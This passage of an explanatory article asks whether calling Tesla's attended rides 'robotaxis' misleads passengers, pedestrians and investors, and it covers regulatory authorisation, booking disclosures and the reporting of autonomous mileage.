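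Under this scheme, officials must authorise a car before a company can use a reserved word for it, so the company cannot qualify just by declaring its own car Level 4. That removes the main weakness of a rule based on SAE levels. But an authorised car may still carry an attendant, so passengers would not know from the word whether one would be on board.

### Who is misled, and at what cost

Tesla's best defence of the name is that its passengers know what they are getting. California customers must download the app and accept the terms before booking, and the app alerts them that the ride will use a Level 2 system. When the car arrives, they can see the driver. Electrek called the service functionally no different from an Uber whose driver turns on FSD. Passengers would probably notice that too, so the name seems unlikely to put them in danger.

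But some passengers choose a robotaxi because they don't want a driver. Tesla told the CPUC that children travelling alone in autonomous cars would be "free from the risk of driver misconduct". A Bay Area car doesn't offer that advantage because an employee drives it, and a customer who skimmed the terms at sign-up might not find out until the car arrives. Waymo's proposal to require consent before every trip would prevent this, though Tesla objects that consent could be difficult to obtain from some passengers with disabilities or limited English. A line on the booking screen stating that an employee will be driving would solve most of the problem without requiring consent.

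In Austin, passengers could see the monitor but not whether the car needed one.

The greater danger is to people outside the taxis. An owner who hears that Tesla's robotaxis drive themselves may trust similar software in a private car too much, endangering pedestrians who have never seen the app's disclaimers. There is no good estimate of how often this happens. But in test-track experiments with supervised cars, some drivers crashed even after explicit instructions about the system's limits, so disclaimers may not be enough.

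Investors can't see inside the cars, and the value of a robotaxi business depends on removing the employee's wages, so the difference between 380,000 and 2.5 million miles matters a great deal to them. Tesla published both numbers in July, but it gave no such breakdown for the 10 million "autonomous" miles it announced in December.
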